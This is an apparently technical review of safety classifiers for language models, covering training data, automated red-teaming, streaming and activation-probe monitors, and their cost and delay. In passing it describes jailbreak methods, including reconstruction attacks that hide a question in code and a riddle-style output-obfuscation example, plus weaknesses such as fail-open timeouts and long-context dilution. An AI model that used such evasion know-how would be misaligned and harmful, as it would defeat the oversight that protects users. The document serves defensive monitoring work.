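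The first term rewards the correct "safe" or "unsafe" verdict, and the second rewards naming the correct rule. If SingGuard correctly calls a post unsafe but cites the wrong rule, it earns 0.8. SingGuard gives a quick verdict before it reasons, and Ant Group found that after supervised training the reasoning could just justify that verdict. The developers therefore excluded the first word from the reinforcement update, so that training rewards the reasoning, including when it corrects a wrong first verdict.

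Expert judgments are expensive, but large labelled datasets are still useful even when a model has learned to apply a policy. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Errors copied from other models

Most developers save money by having language models provide or check the labels, but a classifier can inherit those models' mistakes. *DT-Guard* (2026) collected 1,918,565 raw samples from existing sources and had a single model, GLM-5.1, label the intent, category and safety of each. It then compared GLM-5.1's safety labels with the originals and added several rounds of voting and expert checks.

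Comparing two labels can reveal an error only when the labels differ. As a made-up example, a dataset has 1,000 items, 100 of them with wrong labels, and the developers remove every item where a second model disagrees with the label. The second model is also wrong on 100 items. If its mistakes are unrelated to the dataset's, about 10 wrong labels remain among 820 items, or 1.2%. If half of its mistakes fall on items that the dataset also got wrong, 50 remain among 900, or 5.6%. Shared mistakes are quite likely when a similar model produced the original labels.

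The filter also removes correctly labelled items that the second model got wrong, which may be the subtle cases that a new classifier most needs to learn. Mistral's cleaning has this weakness because it discards samples on which the dataset and the model disagree. Ant Group treats unclear samples from public datasets as hard cases and sends them to several models for new labels. It keeps a sample only if the models agree with each other and with their own repeated answers. On a human-labelled set, this method correctly judged whether content was safe more than 90% of the time. Up to one label in ten could still be wrong, and *SingGuard* acknowledges that its checks can't fully remove bias from the labelling models.

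Wrong labels also affect tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed its classifier's remaining errors and concluded that most of the prompts it seemed to miss were mislabeled as harmful in the benchmark. The developers were judging their own product, but *CourtGuard* also reversed some benchmark labels after comparing them with written policies. Training a classifier to agree with wrong labels could raise its benchmark score while making its decisions less accurate.

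### Generated text and real traffic

Prompts that a language model writes freely tend to be clean and similar in style, while people misspell words, change the subject and leave out context. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that such uniform prompts can inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. Its developers therefore imitated the style of real text collections and systematically combined it with different attack patterns and framings. This probably makes the prompts more realistic, but it can reproduce only the habits that the developers noticed.

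Anthropic generates much of the training data for its classifiers but uses real conversations to calibrate and test them. Sharma and colleagues set thresholds partly with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured refusals on a sample of traffic from Anthropic's service. They advise other developers to include real traffic in their tests, so that they could catch a classifier that performs well on generated prompts but blocks too many real ones before launching it.

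Testing in different languages can reveal similar gaps. On two multilingual benchmarks, Shieldstral's F1 for judging prompts was 91.4% in English, 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian. Its F1 for judging Indonesian responses was 94.1%, so it can evidently process the language. An operator would need to test prompts and responses separately, in the languages its users write.

### Attacks missing from the data

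Training on some alterations helps a classifier catch attacks it hasn't seen. Sharma and colleagues built 5,681 jailbreak attempts with techniques they had left out of the training alterations, and their classifiers helped the system refuse more than 95% of held-out attempts. But the same researchers designed both the training alterations and the test, and an outside attacker may use kinds of trick they didn't consider.

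Anthropic later found two such kinds, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text and have the protected model put it back together. Output obfuscation attacks have the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that its answer looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt.

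More training examples would not necessarily solve the second problem. If an answer about a dangerous chemical refers only to food flavourings, a classifier that sees only the answer may be unable to tell it from a recipe. Anthropic moved to an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues still trained it on synthetic data by the 2025 method, and found that an ordinary input classifier could judge exchanges without any special training. Human red-teamers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the new design than in the old one. The existing training data was good enough once the classifier also had the prompt.

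### Automated red-teaming

Developers can also have a program search for attacks and add the successful ones to the training data. For its first system, Anthropic had a model plan a long conversation meant to get past the safeguards, fill in each stage, and reuse earlier successes as examples. Anthropic then added roughly as many harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and questions made up less than 2% of the training samples.

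Many "successful" attacks produced harmful text that didn't answer the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared each answer with one from an unrestricted model and kept only the attacks that obtained similar information. They didn't use automated red-teaming to train their second system because the harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the data noisy.

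*DARWIN* (2026) connects the attacker to the classifier more directly. For each training prompt, the attacker, a program, tries different disguises until the classifier mislabels the prompt or the attacker reaches a set limit. The classifier then trains on the disguised prompt with the correct label. The attacker disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so odd formats appear with both labels. As the classifier improves, the attacker has to find new mistakes, but it can find only those that its own disguises can expose.

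OpenAI has used large-scale automated red-teaming to improve the protected model itself rather than a separate classifier. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against its own models and then used to make GPT-5.6 more resistant, especially to prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model processes). GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks that target content rules, which may be one reason GPT-5.6 Sol resisted so few of OpenAI's severe biology jailbreaks.

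*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of a system that supplies training data to a live classifier. The Chinese company Sangfor has used the system since April 2026 as the main way to update its 1.7-billion-parameter classifier. The system looks for two kinds of failure. In one, a familiar harmful request arrives in a new form, such as classical Chinese or mathematical symbols. In the other, the wording is ordinary but the subject is new to the classifier. For example, one bank found that the classifier was letting through requests for help with gambling.

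Sangfor's security staff collect new forms of attack from customers, research papers, forums and their own tests. The system can search for new subjects automatically. It converts each conversation x into a vector φ(x), a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the ten closest training examples:

s(x) = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

x′ stands for each of the ten neighbours in turn. The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings, so a high score means nothing similar appears in the training data. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training examples' scores and groups them by subject. When a group has at least 30 conversations, a person decides whether it represents a new kind of harm.

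Once staff confirm a problem, the system takes over:

1. Language models generate about 4,000 samples. For a new form of attack, they work out its style and apply it to known harmful and harmless prompts. For a new subject, they write harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subject, such as how to discourage gambling.
2. Other checks remove faulty samples and look for gaps in the batch.
3. The system runs the deployed classifier on the new samples and concentrates the training set on its mistakes. If the classifier blocks almost everything in classical Chinese, for example, it needs more harmless examples in that style.
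4. The system retrains the classifier, diagnoses what is still wrong and chooses the next step, which may be another round of data.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, while the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further human help, and people had to take over on the other one. In tests on six of the new threats, the updated classifier did better than fixed classifiers of up to nine billion parameters. That comparison favours Sangfor's model, since it had trained on those threats and the fixed ones had not, but it shows that a classifier left unchanged can do worse on new threats than one that is updated.

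Ming and colleagues have automated the repair more fully than the discovery of threats. The search for new subjects can't reliably find familiar requests that are disguised in a new way, so people still have to notice new jailbreaks and supply at least 30 examples of each. The count of 15 threats also leaves out any attack that nobody had noticed.

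## Checking text while it is being generated

Chat services usually show users an answer as the protected model writes it. A classifier that runs only on the finished answer flags harmful text after the user has read it. Withholding the answer until it has been checked prevents this but delays every user, and the great majority asked for nothing harmful. The classifier therefore has to check a response while it is still being written.

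Judging a response before it is finished can be hard even for a person. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Unlike a check on finished text, a streaming classifier can stop a response that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one only after the user has seen the dangerous part. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming classifiers commonly block too many harmless answers on sensitive subjects and miss more jailbreaks because they can't see the later text.

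### Prompt and response together

In Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers system, built by Sharma and colleagues, one classifier checked the prompt and another scored the response as it was generated, without access to the prompt. Reconstruction and output obfuscation attacks exploited this separation.

Cunningham and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, an attacker hides a question in code by splitting it into short functions that each return a word or two. The prompt asks the model to join the words and to answer with a pair of brackets after every letter, so the prompt looks like ordinary code and the answer looks like noise. In the second, the user sets a riddle about how to capture "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The model's answer describes how to make hydrochloric acid from hydrogen and salt without naming any of the three. The clues that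 identify them are in the prompt.

An exchange classifier first reads the prompt alone. As the protected model generates its response, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and all earlier output. The operator stores the classifier's computations for text it has already read, a technique called prompt caching, so each batch requires little more computation than processing the new tokens.

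This also helps against the question hidden in the code. The protected model has to put the fragments together before it can answer, and the result often resembles the ciphers that Anthropic had trained its classifiers to block. The classifier can therefore catch the question a few words into the response, even if the disguise worked on the prompt. However, the exchange classifier was about 50% more expensive to run than the two separate classifiers, because a larger model now had to read the output.

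Giving a classifier the prompt also creates a risk that it will base its label on the prompt and ignore the response. Lenin and colleagues found this in their 0.8-billion-parameter open-weight classifier. In their first training set of 478,532 responses, about 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well in training by predicting the label from the prompt. To test for this, they paired a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, and the classifier handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. A classifier with this fault may cut off a refusal at its first word.

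Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 more responses and averaged its weights with those of the original. In the new data, every safe response had an unsafe counterpart, and about half of the unsafe responses began harmlessly. Average F1 on six benchmarks rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and false positives fell by 38%. These figures may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the developers chose the new data partly by studying the classifier's errors on the same benchmarks. They did screen out copies of the test items.

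### How an activation probe works

An activation probe reuses computation that the protected model has already done, whereas an exchange classifier is a second language model that has to read the whole conversation. At each of its layers, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which depend on the token and all the text before it, including the prompt. The model uses these activations to choose the next token and normally discards them afterwards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the information they hold to the model's "gut intuitions" about a request.

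Cunningham and colleagues use the simplest kind of probe, a linear one:

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is a single list of the activations at token t from the layers that the probe reads. W contains one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b to get a logit z_t. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts the logit into a probability of harm, so a logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a negative logit gives less. Training changes only W and b and leaves the protected model unchanged.

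The probe produces a new score at every token, and a single flag is enough to stop the response. An answer of 1,000 tokens thus gives it 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm. To reduce this risk, the developers average the logits over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

Suppose M is 4 and the last four logits are −4, −4, 5 and −4. On its own, the 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.99, which would probably stop the response. The average is (−4 − 4 + 5 − 4) / 4 = −1.75, which corresponds to 0.15. With Anthropic's 16-token window, if the other 15 logits are all −4, the average is −3.44 and the probability is 0.03.

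Averaging also delays detection. If harmful text raises the logit from −4 to 5 and keeps it there, the 16-token average rises above zero only at the eighth harmful token. The user might see about six more words, which matters little when the danger lies in a long set of instructions.

In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which requires the system to store only one number for each conversation:

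m_t = α · z_t + (1 − α) · m_{t−1}

The constant α determines how much a single token counts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a probe of this kind at Google DeepMind with α = 0.5. At that setting, a single token scoring 5 after a long run of −4s raises the average to 0.5, a probability of 0.62. With α = 0.12, which is roughly equivalent to a 16-token window, the average reaches only −2.92, a probability of 0.05. The operator has to choose α as carefully as the window length.

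Lenin and colleagues argue against long averages because a rule that needs a long run of high scores can't catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Ordinary benchmarks contain few such answers, so they don't reveal the problem. Their English classifier stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two in a row score at least 0.70. The lone spike of 0.99 in the example would stop the response under this rule, but not under Anthropic's average. The right rule depends on the policy. Useful instructions for making a chemical weapon take many sentences, so Anthropic loses little by waiting. A classifier that also covers threats or encouragement of self-harm may need to react to a few words.

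### Harmless openings with harmful endings

The training data has one label for each exchange, but the probe scores every token. Two exchanges might start with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, and only one might continue with a dangerous procedure and be labeled "harmful". If training applied each label equally to every token, the shared paragraph would count as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. With equal numbers of both kinds of exchange, the probe would learn to give this harmless paragraph a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

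Anthropic's solution is to let some tokens count for more than others. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is a weighted sum:

loss = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The function ℓ is the usual penalty on a predicted probability p, which is −ln(p) when y is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y is 0. The second formula is a softmax, which gives more weight to tokens with higher logits. When the temperature τ is near zero, almost all the weight goes to the token with the highest logit, and when τ is very large, all tokens count almost equally. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

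Take an invented exchange with four averaged logits: −4, −4, −4 and 3. The softmax gives the last token 99.7% of the weight and the first three about 0.1% each. The loss then depends on the label as follows:

| Weighting | Exchange labelled harmful | Exchange labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens equal | 3.03 | 0.78 |
| Softmax | 0.06 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has done what the developers want by giving low scores to the opening and a high score once the harm appeared. Equal weighting penalizes it heavily for the three low scores, while the softmax hardly penalizes it at all. If the exchange is harmless, the last score is a false alarm that would have stopped the response. Equal weighting dilutes this error with three correct scores, while the softmax applies almost the full penalty.

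The probe can't avoid the penalty by giving every token a low score, because the weights always add up to 1. In a harmful exchange with logits of −4, −4, −4 and −2, the last token has the highest score, so it still gets about 71% of the weight and has the most influence on training. Weighting tokens by the absolute value of the logit would bring back the original problem, because a confident "harmless" score in the opening would get as much weight as an equally confident "harmful" score later.

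### Tests on recorded attacks

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No classifier had been trained on these exchanges. The developers set every classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat. An attack counted as successful if it obtained a harmful answer and the classifier never flagged the exchange.

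The probe with neither averaging nor softmax weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. The developers also tried two losses based on the highest score so far in the exchange, which match how a single flag stops a response. Both did worse than softmax weighting, perhaps because training on a maximum adjusts the probe at only one token at a time.

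Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against a probe that read all the model's layers, and more often against probes that read fewer. The all-layer probe performed better than the smaller of two external classifiers (separate models that read the text) and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

The 1.4% figure is probably a little low. The developers compared designs on the same exchanges they used to report the result. They also counted an attack as stopped even if the flag came after the harmful part had appeared, and they acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success rate. The exchanges were recordings, so the attackers could not adapt to the probe.

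The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the external classifiers did. Setting all the thresholds on WildChat equalises the flag rate for ordinary conversation, but such questions are only a small part of it. Two classifiers with the same overall rate can therefore flag harmless science questions at quite different rates.

Long conversations may be another weakness. Anthropic cut the test exchanges at 20,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues studied only prompts, and only requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, partly because a few harmful sentences can have little effect on an average over a very long document. They got better results with a design that takes the highest-scoring token, and with another that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which is close to Anthropic's sliding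 window. Google has since used what the team learned to deploy probes in Gemini.

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, provides separate evidence that combining information from several tokens helps. It tested small classifiers attached to the activations of Qwen3.5-9B. A version that treated each token on its own averaged an F1 of 0.795 on eight benchmarks of text responses, while a version that carried a running summary of earlier tokens averaged 0.860. However, the simpler version did better on prompts about cyberattacks and dangerous materials, scoring 0.833 against 0.789.

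### Combining a probe with a classifier

A probe and an external classifier can share the decision. Cunningham and colleagues take a weighted average of their logits:

z = α · z_probe + (1 − α) · z_classifier

(This α is the probe's share of the decision, not the moving average's α.) Suppose α is 0.5 and the system blocks the answer when z is above zero. For a disguised attack, the probe might give 3 and the classifier −1. The average is 1, so the system stops the attack, though the classifier alone would have missed it. For a harmless chemistry question, the probe might give 2 and the classifier −5. The average is −1.5, so the user gets an answer that the probe alone would have blocked.

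On the recorded attacks, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let far fewer attacks through than either did alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly, although that pair costs more to run. The developers explain that the two external classifiers ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious in more similar orders than the probe and the Haiku-based classifier did, so they could correct fewer of each other's mistakes. The probe was trained on the same kind of data as the external classifiers, so the difference probably comes from reading activations instead of text.

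For each pair, the developers chose the α that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set itself, which would normally make the results look better than they are. But for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, equal weights worked almost as well as the best α, so the tuning can't explain much of the gain. Anthropic's production system gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and runs the classifier only when the probe's score is high enough.

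Kramár and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They accepted the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, to classify the cases in between. The combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or Gemini alone, with false positives weighted most heavily, but the error bars were wide.

### The cost of a probe per token

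A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. If the protected model has L layers and each produces d activations, the probe needs about 2 × L × d operations per token. A separate language model with N parameters needs about 2 × N operations per token.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. They calculate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a classifier needs about 8 billion. The first figure assumes 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, which is wrong for this model. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, prints Google's own description of the architecture, with 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The number of layers may come from the previous generation, because *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer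 Residual Streams* (2026) lists 46 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The corrected calculation is:

2 × 62 × 5,376 ≈ 667,000 operations per token

The figure for the smaller model is consistent with *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which gives it about 3.9 billion parameters for text; twice that is 7.8 billion. The separate classifier therefore needs about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe. The paper's own figures would make the ratio about 21,000, but in either case the probe needs almost no computation.

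Counting operations leaves out some of the overhead. The serving software has to collect the activations, start extra small computations and send out the scores without delaying the protected model. In *PGuard*, the simplest version at first reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 2.4% to 3.7%, depending on the model. After the developers reorganised the work and scored only some of the tokens, the reduction was 0.2% to 1.2%.

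A probe also works with only one model. Its weights are fitted to that model's activations, so the developer has to train a new probe for each protected model. A company that uses the protected model through another company's service usually can't read the activations, so it has to use a text classifier.

### Labelling every token

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier with a streaming version that checks text as it is generated. The Qwen team at Alibaba released this version in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It is a separate language model that reads the conversation alongside the protected model and passes its last-layer activations to small classification heads rather than writing a verdict. One head judges the user's prompt. Another labels each token of the response as safe, controversial or unsafe as soon as the protected model produces it. Any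 token not labeled safe also gets a harm category.

Anthropic's loss leaves the probe to find out where the harm starts. The Qwen team instead marks the place in the training data, in three steps:

1. For each token in an unsafe response, the developers take the text up to that point and have several language models continue it. A version of Qwen3Guard that reads finished text then checks the results. The token becomes a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial.
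2. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads the same unfinished text and decides whether it is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
3. The first token that passes both tests marks the start of the harm. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole response, and earlier tokens count as safe.

The second step is necessary because a harmless phrase can make a harmful continuation very likely. For example, after a request for a bomb recipe, "Sure, here are the steps" will nearly always lead to something dangerous. The method is laborious, since generating ten continuations after each token of a 500-token response would require 5,000 texts. Lenin and colleagues avoid this in their corrective data by generating the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they know exactly where the harmful part begins.

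Qwen3Guard flags a response only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. This smooths the predictions much less than Anthropic's 16-token window does.

The Qwen team tested the timing on 813 responses where people had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. The classifier's first flag fell within that sentence in 86.0% of them. The task was harder when the text also included the protected model's reasoning, which is long and loosely structured. On 569 such samples, the classifier detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases. Since 128 tokens is roughly a paragraph, a service that shows users the model's reasoning could reveal a good deal of unsafe content before the classifier flags it.

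Judging unfinished text also reduces accuracy somewhat. On English responses, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version averaged an F1 of 81.1%, compared with 83.9% for the version that reads finished text. The Qwen team puts the usual loss at about two points. *PGuard*, a paper from developers with a competing product to promote, reports a larger gap on its own set of benchmarks, with scores of 0.830 for the streaming version and 0.866 for the other. The gap was widest on S-Eval, at 0.633 against 0.785.

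The streaming version of Qwen3Guard needs much less computation than repeatedly running a classifier meant for finished text. The Qwen team simulated that repeated checking by resubmitting the whole response after every 32 new tokens. For a response of 1,024 tokens, the classifier would process 16,896 tokens, more than 16 times the length of the response. Prompt caching removes most of this repetition, which is why Anthropic's exchange classifier avoids the problem. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard is still a complete second model, and even the smallest one needs more than a billion operations per token.

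Early detection can be a misleading measure of quality. *PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the unsafe responses it detected were flagged within the first tenth of their length, but this figure doesn't show whether the harm had begun by then. A classifier that judged only the prompt would flag responses even earlier, but it would also stop refusals. The Qwen team's comparison with sentences marked by people is more informative because it can reveal flags that come too early or too late.

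*SentGuard* (2026) argues that token-level verdicts are unstable because fragments of a sentence carry too little meaning. Its classifier checks each sentence when it is complete, while the protected model generates the next one, and a small buffer releases only text that has passed. The user sees the answer a sentence at a time and slightly late, but the classifier has a whole sentence to judge, and a harmful sentence that it catches never reaches the screen.

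## Keeping cost and delay low

A check's cost is the hardware time and memory it uses for each message, and its delay is the time it adds before the user sees any text. Users notice a check only if it delays the answer. Reducing cost can increase delay, and vice versa.

Batching, in which a chip processes many messages together, can lower cost but lengthen delay. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt classifier that takes 45.78 milliseconds (ms) to check a single prompt on an Ascend 910C, an AI chip from Huawei. In batches of 64 it takes 6.64 ms per prompt, so the chip checks about seven times as many prompts in the same time. But the whole batch takes 64 × 6.64 = 425 ms, and if the results arrive together, every user in it waits that long. The 6.64 ms figure therefore reflects the cost per prompt, and quoting it as the delay would be misleading.

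A check can also use a lot of hardware without delaying the answer. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested three guardrails that ran while the protected model generated 200 tokens. None delayed the answer, because each verdict was ready before the answer was finished. However, Llama Guard took up a second graphics processor (GPU) and about 140 GiB of memory. When it shared capacity with the protected model instead, the system could handle only eight requests at a time, down from sixteen. The paper concerns models that work on encrypted text, so the memory figure may not apply to ordinary services.

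### Where to place the check

In a hypothetical example, a protected model takes 400 ms to produce its first word and another 6 seconds to finish the answer, and each check takes 60 ms.

| Placement | First word appears after | If the verdict is "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| On the prompt, before generation | 460 ms | The protected model never runs |
| On the prompt, in parallel with generation | 400 ms | The system discards what the model has begun to write |
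| On the full answer, before release | 6,460 ms | The user sees none of the answer |
| On the answer, after release | 400 ms | The user has already seen some or all of it |

At Uber, a request to a customer-facing AI agent must pass a check before the agent starts, and the response must pass another before the user sees it (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026, *Persona Guardrail*). Neither check overlaps with the agent's work, so the user waits for both in full. But the agent never acts on a blocked request, which matters more for an agent that can book a ride than for a chatbot. A check before generation can't use an activation probe, because the activations don't exist until the protected model has processed the prompt.

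A streaming classifier runs while the model generates its response. The one built by Lenin and colleagues scores each token while the protected model produces the next, so it delays the response only if it is slower than the model. They timed it on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, after it had processed 512 tokens of instructions and prompt. It took 22.2 ms to score one token of one response, and 23.7 ms to score one token in each of 64 responses. Their headline figure of 0.37 ms per token per response is 23.7 ms divided by 64.

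That is a fair measure of cost, but each of the 64 responses still waits 23.7 ms for its score. If the protected model produced a token every 20 ms, the classifier would fall 3.7 ms further behind with each token and be 1.1 seconds behind after 300. It could presumably catch up by scoring several tokens in one step, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. The developers also expect an optimisation they hadn't applied to cut the time for a single response substantially, because most of that time is overhead from starting work on the GPU.

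A service can hold each token in a buffer until the classifier has scored it. According to *Predict, Don't React* (2026), if the classifier is slower than the protected model, buffering mainly delays the start of the answer, and the rest appears at about the classifier's speed. At 23.7 ms per token, that would be 42 tokens a second, still faster than people read.

Larger buffers are more noticeable. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for developers, covers complaints that text from OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud arrives slowly and in big chunks. Some users reported that switching to Azure's asynchronous filter helped. When Microsoft announced that filter, it explained that text goes out immediately instead of being buffered first.

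The system can still cut off an answer after releasing part of it, but it can't take back what the user has read. If the check takes 7 seconds and the protected model writes 50 tokens a second, the user receives about 350 tokens before the check finishes. That may be acceptable for insults, but 350 tokens could include a good part of a dangerous procedure.

### When the check fails or times out

A classifier sometimes returns no verdict because it has crashed, is overloaded or takes too long. The operator has to decide beforehand whether the system then blocks the message (failing closed) or lets it through (failing open). Failing closed turns a classifier outage into an outage of the whole service, while failing open gives attackers a reason to cause failures, for instance by sending inputs that take a very long time to check.

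Whether a system fails open or closed depends partly on when it runs the check. If it waits for a verdict before releasing text, it fails closed unless its developers add a time limit and a rule for what to do when it expires. Checking after release means the system fails open, because the text has already gone out.

An operator could also set the rule by risk, blocking a request when the weapons check is unavailable but allowing it when only the check for rude language is. The operator could also send unchecked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic already does with requests that its classifiers block.

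Uber designed the system to make failures rare and limit their effects. The system sends each check only to working machines in the same region, so the loss of one machine reduces capacity without stopping the others. If a whole region fails, the application can switch to another.

Uber also limits the length of prompts the classifier will process. The system rejects longer prompts, which make up 2.1% of production traffic, before they reach a GPU. According to Pal and colleagues, the classifier wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate requests. If a rejected prompt means a refused request, the length limit may turn away more legitimate users than the classifier's mistakes do.

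Lenin and colleagues trained their classifier on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, they score one window at the start and another at the end, so that an attacker can't hide harmful text behind a long harmless opening or ending. Together the windows cover roughly twice the training length, so the middle of any response longer than that would go unchecked.

A check can also fail without anyone noticing. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red-teaming that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. They recommend testing the system end to end, because a test of the classifier alone wouldn't reveal a message that never reached it.

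### The arithmetic of two-stage screening

In two-stage screening, a cheap classifier checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more expensive one. If running the expensive classifier on everything costs 1, the total cost is:

C = c + p

Here c is the cost of running the first classifier on everything, and p is the share of traffic that it passes on. In Anthropic's first two-stage system, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic:

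C = 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43

The system therefore costs 43% as much as the second classifier would alone, and the first stage accounts for 0.33 / 0.43, or about 77%, of that. The expensive model is now the smaller part of the bill, so a cheaper first stage saves more than a more selective one:

| Cost of first stage (c) | Share passed on (p) | Total (C) | First stage's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
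| 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 | 77% |
| 0.33 | 5% | 0.38 | 87% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.20 | 50% |
| Almost 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 | Almost 0 |

The first and last rows describe Anthropic's systems, and the middle two are hypothetical. Halving the share passed on saves only 5 points, while cutting the first stage's cost to 0.10 saves 23.

The formula also shows when a first stage stops being worthwhile. With c at 0.33, two stages cost more than the second classifier alone once p, the share of traffic passed on, exceeds about two thirds. A nearly free first stage avoids that problem, but the total cost then depends almost entirely on p. If a wave of attacks raised p from 5.5% to 30%, the system in the last row would cost more than five times as much to run, and the operator would need spare capacity to keep up.

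Screening can also reduce recall, because the second classifier only checks what the first one flags. If the first stage catches 98% of violations and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 0.98 × 0.95 = 93%. Operators therefore set a low threshold for the first stage. A false positive at that stage uses some extra computation and may add a short delay, but it doesn't block the user. Anthropic chose a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of the attacks in its internal red-teaming data.

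### Anthropic's production design

Cunningham and colleagues compare the computing cost of four systems, setting the oldest design to 100:

| System | Classifiers | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | One built from Claude Haiku 3.5 and a smaller one | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One built from Claude Haiku 3.5 | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | A small one, then one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 |
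| Production design | A probe, then the probe and a Haiku 4.5 classifier together | 3.5 |

In the production design, the probe scores every exchange, and the Haiku-based classifier runs only on exchanges the probe flags. For these, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the system blocks when that score is above zero, the classifier can overrule the probe only when it is more confident. For example, a probe logit of 2 contributes 1.10, so the classifier's logit has to be below −2.44 for the response to continue.

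Anthropic tested this design in December 2025 on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment that recorded verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, which flagged fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges. Nearly all of the second classifier's work is therefore clearing harmless conversations.

The paper's headline result is a 40-fold reduction in computation for the production design relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four (150 / 3.5 = 43). The reduction is 29-fold relative to the original pair of classifiers and about eightfold relative to the two-stage system. The formula for two-stage screening also predicts a reduction of about eightfold (0.43 / 0.055 = 7.8).

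Screening accounts for only part of the saving. A newer model and more efficient serving had already cut the exchange classifier's cost by a factor of about three before the developers put a first stage in front of it. The two-stage system cut the original cost by a factor of 5.4, so screening accounts for a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3, but the published inputs are approximate.

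These figures compare classifiers with each other, not with the protected model. Anthropic's 2025 system added 23% to the cost of running the protected model. If the system set to 100 had the same overhead, the production design would add about 0.8%.

The production system could perhaps use even less computation. On recorded attacks, a probe and the Haiku-based classifier together stopped more attacks than that classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation. The production system passes on 5.5% of traffic, which uses about an eighteenth. This higher rate leaves some margin for attacks that get lower probe scores than the recorded ones did.

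### OpenAI's small classifiers and Safety Reasoner

OpenAI also screens in two stages. Small, high-recall classifiers first check for a topic such as biology, and then Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal reasoning monitor, runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreak attempts instead.

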